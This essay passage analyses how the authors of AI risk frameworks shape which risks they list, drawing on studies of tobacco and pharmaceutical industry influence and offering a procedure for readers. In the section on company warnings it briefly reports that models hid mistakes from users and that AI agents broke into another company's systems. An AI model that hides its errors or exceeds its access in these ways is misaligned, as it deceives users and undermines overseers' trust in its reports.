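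A comparison of author types could also mislead because one group can set another's agenda. If company policies persuaded officials to concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks, a researcher would record that emphasis as a government priority. Regulators also influence companies. For example, the four risks in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* match those in the EU's code for general-purpose AI, though the match can't show whether companies had influenced the regulators earlier.

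It is just as unclear why the drafters removed large-scale discrimination from the code's list after the first draft. Lobbying could have caused the removal, but so could a decision to leave the subject to the AI Act. Only evidence about how the drafters decided would distinguish the two.

Other studies show that companies try to influence regulation, but provide little evidence about which risks they want officials to stress. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 articles published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France, and found 249 cases that fitted patterns of corporate capture. The most common involved narratives about regulation, such as the claim that it stifles innovation, or violations and contentious interpretations of existing law. A general argument against regulation doesn't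 favour one risk, such as misuse, over another, such as unfairness. The articles also cover periods when companies had strong reasons to lobby, so the count doesn't show how often they use these tactics at other times.

Companies' formal submissions look less one-sided than this might suggest. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared six kinds of commenter. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence overall. Comments from governments, universities and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and legal sources.

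This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information in public comments. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone probably aren't a means of regulatory capture. But companies may have more influence elsewhere. One of Wei's interviewees thought the period before officials draft a law was potentially the most important, and much of the advocacy interviewees described takes place in private. Wei and colleagues also cite a count showing that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. This count measures access to officials, but not whether the lobbyists changed the officials' priorities.

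### Studies that could separate the explanations

A researcher could compare different types of document from the same institution. If emphasis changed with the type of document, authorship could not be the whole explanation. DeepMind's taxonomy of language model risks and its later work on artificial general intelligence already show such a change, as do OpenAI's two frameworks. But these are individual cases, and a proper test would need many companies and universities that had each written both policies and taxonomies. If the companies stressed misuse more than the universities did in both types of document, that would be good evidence that the type of institution also affects emphasis.

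Another approach is to study documents that authors had to write. In 2020, NeurIPS required every submitted paper to include a statement about its broader impact on society. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) explains that authors working on very theoretical subjects could write that such a discussion was not applicable. The conference fixed the document type, the date and the audience, so none of these could explain a difference between company and university authors.

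*AI Ethics Statements* includes affiliation data, so a researcher could compare which harms each group mentioned in these statements. The comparison would need to account for each paper's subject, because a company team that builds recommendation systems and a university team that proves theorems will foresee different harms, whatever their employers want. If the researcher matched papers by subject, the 122 with only industry authors might be too few.

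Tran and colleagues did something similar with public comments. They held document type and length constant and still found differences between author types, which is evidence that institutions can matter in other ways. However, they measured which sources commenters cited rather than which risks they stressed. Organisations also chose whether to comment, and the team included only AI dockets to which the government had responded. Coding the same comments for misuse, discrimination and loss of control would test the common claim much more directly.

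A study could hold the author constant by following researchers who change employers. If a group of academics began to write more about misuse after joining companies, their new employers might be responsible. But everyone's interests may have changed during the same years, so the study would need to compare them with similar colleagues who stayed at universities. It would also need to check what they wrote before moving, because a researcher who was already growing more interested in misuse may have joined a company for that reason.

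Blind coding would address a different problem, coders' expectations. A coder who thinks companies are superficial about ethics might score a borderline passage as a brief mention in a company document but as a full discussion in a university one. Schiff and colleagues limited this bias by having coders look for explicit keywords or unambiguous discussion, but they do not describe hiding the authors' names.

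Hiding the author would be difficult because a company's safety framework usually refers to its own models and products. A researcher could remove these references and ask the coders to guess who wrote each document. If they guessed no better than chance, their expectations about companies could hardly explain the results. Blind coding would make the measurement fairer, but the documents would still differ in type, date and subject.

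None of these methods shows why an author included one risk and left out another. Schiff and colleagues recommend interviewing the people who write the documents to find out. Those people may not remember their reasons or be free to discuss them, so earlier drafts would be a valuable check. If a draft covered discrimination and the company's lawyers deleted the passage to avoid liability, that would be more direct evidence of an institutional effect than any count of risks in finished documents.

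## How far can a reader trust a single framework?

Trusting a framework can mean believing that the risks it lists are real, that the list is complete, or that the order reflects how important the risks are. A framework's authorship is a poor reason to reject a risk it lists, but a better reason to wonder what the author left out. It can also help explain the order, if the author meant to rank the risks.

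### Real risks, complete lists and meaningful order

Whether a risk is real depends on what AI systems can do and how people use them. Suppose a company's framework warns that criminals could use a language model to write malicious software, and a critic dismisses the warning, saying the company would rather blame its customers than its product. The critic may be right about the motive, but criminals could still use the model that way. Philosophers call the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from the genetic fallacy.

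A motive for listing a risk weakens the listing as evidence that the risk is serious. If a company would have listed misuse whether or not it was a serious problem, readers learn little from seeing it on the list. They should then judge the risk as they would have without the framework, rather than dismiss it as imaginary. China's framework, for example, lists foreign export controls on chips as a safety risk, and the Chinese state has an obvious interest in objecting to those controls. But a sudden loss of chips or software could still leave an important system without repairs or updates.

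Authorship matters more when readers can't check the evidence. If a company reports that an unreleased model did something dangerous in a private test, outsiders mostly have to decide whether to trust the company. Readers can reasonably doubt such a report, as long as they treat it as unconfirmed rather than false.

A framework's completeness is harder to check than any single entry. A listed risk usually comes with an explanation, an example or a reference, but readers have nothing to examine for a risk the author left out. They can only ask how the author chose the entries. That choice depends partly on the author's responsibilities, customers and expertise, so it is reasonable to consider them. Readers can also doubt completeness without suspecting bad faith. The average framework in the AI Risk Repository covers only 8 of 24 risk subdomains, so they should expect gaps in a framework whoever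 wrote it.

A reader should check that a list of risks is ranked before trusting its order. NIST's profile of generative AI risks, for instance, lists them alphabetically. Even a ranked list may suit its author's job better than the reader's. A hospital choosing software to schedule appointments has more reason to worry about unequal performance across groups of patients than about biological weapons, even if the weapons are the greater danger to the world.

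### What medicine has measured

The best measurements of how financial ties affect published research come from medicine. *Why review articles on the health-effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995. Two trained assessors rated each article's quality without knowing who had written it or what the study was testing. The assessors and one of the study's authors also classified each article's conclusion. The team counted an article as industry-affiliated if its authors were known to have received tobacco industry funding or taken part in industry-sponsored activities.

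According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998), 29 of the 31 reviews by industry-affiliated authors (about 94%) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). Overall, 39 of the 106 reviews (37%) reached that conclusion.

Barnes and Bero also calculated an odds ratio of 88.4, after adjusting for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review. BMJ treated these odds as probabilities and reported that affiliated reviews were 88 times more likely to find no harm. They were about seven times as likely to do so (94% against 13%). Odds are the number of reviews that reached a conclusion divided by the number that did not, which gives 29 to 2 (14.5) for affiliated reviews and 10 to 65 (0.154) for the others. The first figure is about 94 times the second, and the adjustments reduce this to 88. The estimate is also very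 uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 477, partly because only two affiliated reviews did not find passive smoking harmless.

The study doesn't show that tobacco money changed anyone's mind, since the industry could have chosen researchers who already doubted the danger. The distinction hardly matters to someone reading one of these reviews, because the author's affiliation was a strong clue to the conclusion either way.

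Sponsorship has a much smaller measured effect in research on drugs and medical devices. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* says those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

| Outcome | Ratio, sponsored to other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
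|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |

These are ratios of probabilities, so they are easier to interpret than the odds ratio for passive smoking. If half of independent studies found that a treatment worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored studies did. The evidence on harms is too limited to show a difference.

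Poor methods don't seem to explain the gap. The Cochrane team found no difference on most standard measures of a study's reliability, and sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping participants or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. However, the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often (a ratio of 0.83). Lisa Bero co-wrote both the passive smoking study and, with four others, the Cochrane review, so the two are not completely independent.

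The effect is not clear in every field. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies on surgery, five of which found a link between sponsorship and positive results. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link in 67 trials of supplements in infant formula. But 32 of its 40 industry-sponsored trials (80%) had positive conclusions, compared with seven of 11 with other funding (64%). The ratio is about 1.26, almost the same as Cochrane's figure for effectiveness. The sample was probably too small to distinguish an effect of that size from chance.

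The amount of industry involvement also seems to matter in newer research. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those that also had other funding.

Bero (2018), in *Influences on evidence*, thinks the differences arise mostly from which questions researchers ask and which results they publish. In one study, her team compared the trials that companies submitted to US regulators for 33 new drugs with the papers published later. The papers left out 41 main outcomes that the regulators had seen, none favourable to the drug, and added 15 outcomes that the regulators had not seen, all favourable. Even if every published number was accurate, doctors who read only the papers would have thought the drugs worked better than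 they did. A risk framework could mislead in the same way by listing real risks but omitting important ones.

### Choosing topics instead of conclusions

These studies are still an imperfect guide to AI risk frameworks. A drug trial tests whether a treatment works, so the manufacturer's preferred result is usually obvious. Writing a framework mainly involves choosing which subjects to cover, and it is much less obvious which subjects would please a company. We therefore can't use the ratio of 1.27 for favourable results to estimate how often a company framework will leave out discrimination or job losses.

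Research on how sponsors choose topics is a closer comparison. Bero describes a sample of 213 nutrition trials in which 67% of the studies sponsored by the food industry tested changes to specific nutrients, which a company could add to a product and advertise. Trials with other funding also looked at whole foods and combinations of foods. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of food industry projects, 40% of which concerned physical inactivity and 10% highly processed food.

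Neither example gives the corresponding percentage for other funders, so they suggest a preference but don't show how large it is. More broadly, *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that researchers disagree about whether links with industry have significantly skewed university research towards private needs.

Bero's example of Coca-Cola shows why readers should judge a risk list's accuracy and completeness separately. The company funded research on the benefits of exercise rather than the harms of sugar. Exercise can still be beneficial even though a soft drink company paid for the research, but someone who read only that research could learn very little about sugar.

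An author can also choose a convenient part of a topic. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes the Center for Indoor Air Research, which tobacco companies founded in 1988. About 70% of the projects that went through its scientific review concerned indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives reviewed a separate group of projects, and almost two-thirds of these concerned second-hand smoke. But most projects in that group measured people's exposure rather than health effects. Similarly, a framework's entry on discrimination could discuss offensive text and ignore biased hiring decisions, and someone counting topics would still record discrimination as covered.

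A researcher can prefer one topic without having a conflict of interest. Bero reserves that term for cases where a secondary interest, such as personal financial gain, could unduly influence professional judgement. She does not count the beliefs and experiences that affect what all researchers study. Financial conflicts worry her more because they can push many researchers in the same direction. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* also finds that the evidence of bias is strongest for commercial sponsorship and financial ties.

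By this definition, an academic who writes about fairness because she cares about it has an interest, while an employee whose shares rise when a model sells well has a conflict. A safety researcher at a non-profit may fall between the two. He might hold the same views without his salary, but his employer may depend on donors who share them.

A funding statement can help readers identify conflicts of interest, but it may leave out the most important details. Three-quarters of the passive smoking reviews did not disclose their funding. Bero also describes a study of Japanese couples that tobacco companies funded to challenge evidence linking second-hand smoke to lung cancer. The published paper acknowledged the companies' money, but did not disclose that a law firm working for the industry had managed the project or that an industry scientist had supervised it. A reader of an AI framework should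 therefore try to find out who chose its categories as well as who paid for it.

### Should a company's warning carry more weight?

People often give more weight to a statement that goes against its author's interests, because the author had a reason not to make it. In the passive smoking study, this rule would give more weight to the two industry-affiliated reviews that did not find smoke harmless than to unaffiliated reviews that reached the same conclusion.

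The rule is harder to apply to an AI company that warns about losing control of its own models. An example is OpenAI's September 2026 reports on misaligned behaviour, such as models hiding mistakes from users.

On one reading, the reports are an admission that could hurt the company. Customers may hesitate to give important work to a model that hides its mistakes, and regulators may use the reports to justify new rules. A company that only wanted to protect sales would have kept quiet. On this reading, the reports deserve more weight than a similar warning from a critic with nothing to lose.

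On the other reading, such warnings are advertising. A model that can outwit the people testing it sounds powerful, and the same abilities could make it valuable to customers. A cigarette company gets no similar benefit from saying that its product causes cancer. Warnings can also build support for strict rules that a large developer can follow but smaller rivals can't. OpenAI, for example, pays for the extra computing that its new monitoring requires. If governments made such monitoring compulsory, competitors would have to pay for it too, and smaller ones might struggle to build the system at all.

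Both readings could be partly true, and an example with invented numbers shows how much the choice between them matters. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's models pose a serious risk of loss of control. Suppose also that the company would publish a warning 60% of the time if the risk were serious, but only 10% of the time if it were not. After seeing the warning, the reader should raise the estimate to 60/(60 + 10), or about 86%.

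If a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a risk is serious, a company's warning should change that estimate only if the company is more likely to publish it in one case than the other. If the company would publish 60% of the time when the risk is serious, and publicity and helpful regulation would lead it to publish 40% of the time when it isn't, the estimate rises to 60/(60 + 40), or 60%. This is much weaker evidence than a warning the company would rarely publish without a serious risk. If it would publish equally often either way, the estimate should stay at 50%. A self-serving motive can therefore leave a warning with no value as evidence, but the warning should lower the estimate only if the company would publish more often when the risk was not serious.

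The details of a warning can help a reader decide how to interpret it. A company risks little by saying in general terms that future AI could escape human control, and the statement may attract attention. A description of a particular failure is easier to check, more embarrassing and more useful to the company's critics. It also matters whether the company disclosed the failure voluntarily. OpenAI's reports followed news coverage of an episode it had kept private, so they may partly have been an attempt to limit the damage.

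Actions that require a sacrifice, such as OpenAI's pause in some of its training, are stronger evidence of concern than words, especially if competitors don't have to do the same. But they don't prove that a company has estimated the danger correctly.

The rule should apply to every author. In her account of the tobacco industry, Bero expects public health groups to stress harm when they describe risks, and companies to minimise it. AI safety organisations could have a similar reason to stress loss of control, since their funding may depend on it. If one of them published a test that lowered its estimate of the risk, that result would deserve extra weight too.

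### What a second or third framework adds

Reading more frameworks can fill in omissions, but the benefit depends on how much they overlap. Suppose each framework covers 8 of 24 categories, chosen independently and at random. The chance that one framework omits a particular category is two-thirds. The chance that two both omit it is four-ninths, so together they should cover five-ninths of the categories, or about 13. Three frameworks should cover about 17. It would take eight to reduce the expected number of missing categories below one.

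Real authors do not choose independently. They read one another's work, and some risks are much better known than others. The table compares the simple calculation with two less favourable cases. In the middle row, authors still choose independently, but 12 categories each appear in 60% of frameworks and the other 12 each appear in one framework in 15. In the last row, all the frameworks share six categories, and each adds two that no other framework has.

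| | Two frameworks | Three frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent choices, all categories equally common | 13.3 | 16.9 |
| Independent choices, half the categories common and half rare | 11.6 | 13.5 |
| Six of the eight categories shared | 10 | 12 |

Some real risk categories are as rare as those in the middle row. Slattery and colleagues found AI welfare (the possible interests and rights of AI systems) in only two of their 74 frameworks. Someone who read ten of the 74 at random would have about a 25% chance of encountering it. Risks from several AI systems interacting appeared in about 7% of the frameworks.

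Readers may hope that frameworks from different author types have different gaps. We can test this for the three risks in the common claim with the AI Risk Repository counts from an earlier section. The next table gives, for each risk, the chance that at least one of two randomly chosen documents covers it.

| Pair of documents | Unfair discrimination | Cyberattacks and weapons | AI pursuing its own goals | Average number of the three risks covered |
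|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two company documents | 90% | 94% | 48% | 2.32 |
| Two university documents | 82% | 72% | 77% | 2.30 |
| One of each | 85% | 86% | 64% | 2.35 |

Mixing author types hardly improves the average. For loss of control, a mixed pair is better than two company documents but worse than two university documents. The samples are small and most documents are research papers, so other kinds of document could give a different result. Still, the table gives no reason to assume that one company framework and one university framework will fill each other's gaps.

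Readers who combine frameworks can also mistake the number of mentions for a measure of severity. The passive smoking reviews show why such counts can be misleading. Overall, 37% of the reviews concluded that passive smoking was "not harmful", but only 13% of those by authors without industry ties did. Barnes and Bero suggested that the industry might be trying to influence opinion by "flooding the scientific literature" with reviews. A risk's count can also grow for innocent reasons, such as when authors borrow categories from a well-known taxonomy.

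### A procedure for a reader with one framework

A reader with a single framework can check it in five steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a useful test case because it is well known and OpenAI has a financial interest in the subject.

1. Check the document's purpose and date. This framework concerns severe harms, so it is not a general list of AI risks. OpenAI has announced a rewrite, so a reader should look for a newer version before relying on the details.

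2. Judge each listed risk on its evidence, preferring evidence that doesn't depend on the author's word. OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's systems, so a reader need not trust the company's forecasts to take its cyberattack category seriously. Evidence about AI self-improvement, another of the framework's categories, comes largely from inside AI companies, so claims about how close a particular model is to it deserve more caution.

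3. Look for gaps with the help of a longer list. Slattery and colleagues recommend their 24 subdomains as a checklist for organisations. OpenAI's three tracked categories fall into only two of these, one on cyberattacks and weapons and one on dangerous capabilities. Some of its safeguards and research topics bear on a third, AI pursuing its own goals. Discrimination, job losses and most of the other subdomains are absent. The checklist has an author too, and it grew out of a DeepMind taxonomy, so a framework that covered all 24 could still be incomplete.

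4. Look at what each risk triggers instead of its place in the list. All three tracked categories can delay a release until safeguards are in place, so their order says little about which one OpenAI considers worst.

5. Choose the next document by what the current one lacks, whoever wrote it. For discrimination, misinformation and jobs, a good choice would be DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy of language model risks, even though it also comes from an AI company. A reader worried about loss of control would need a third document, such as the overview of catastrophic risks by Hendrycks and colleagues.
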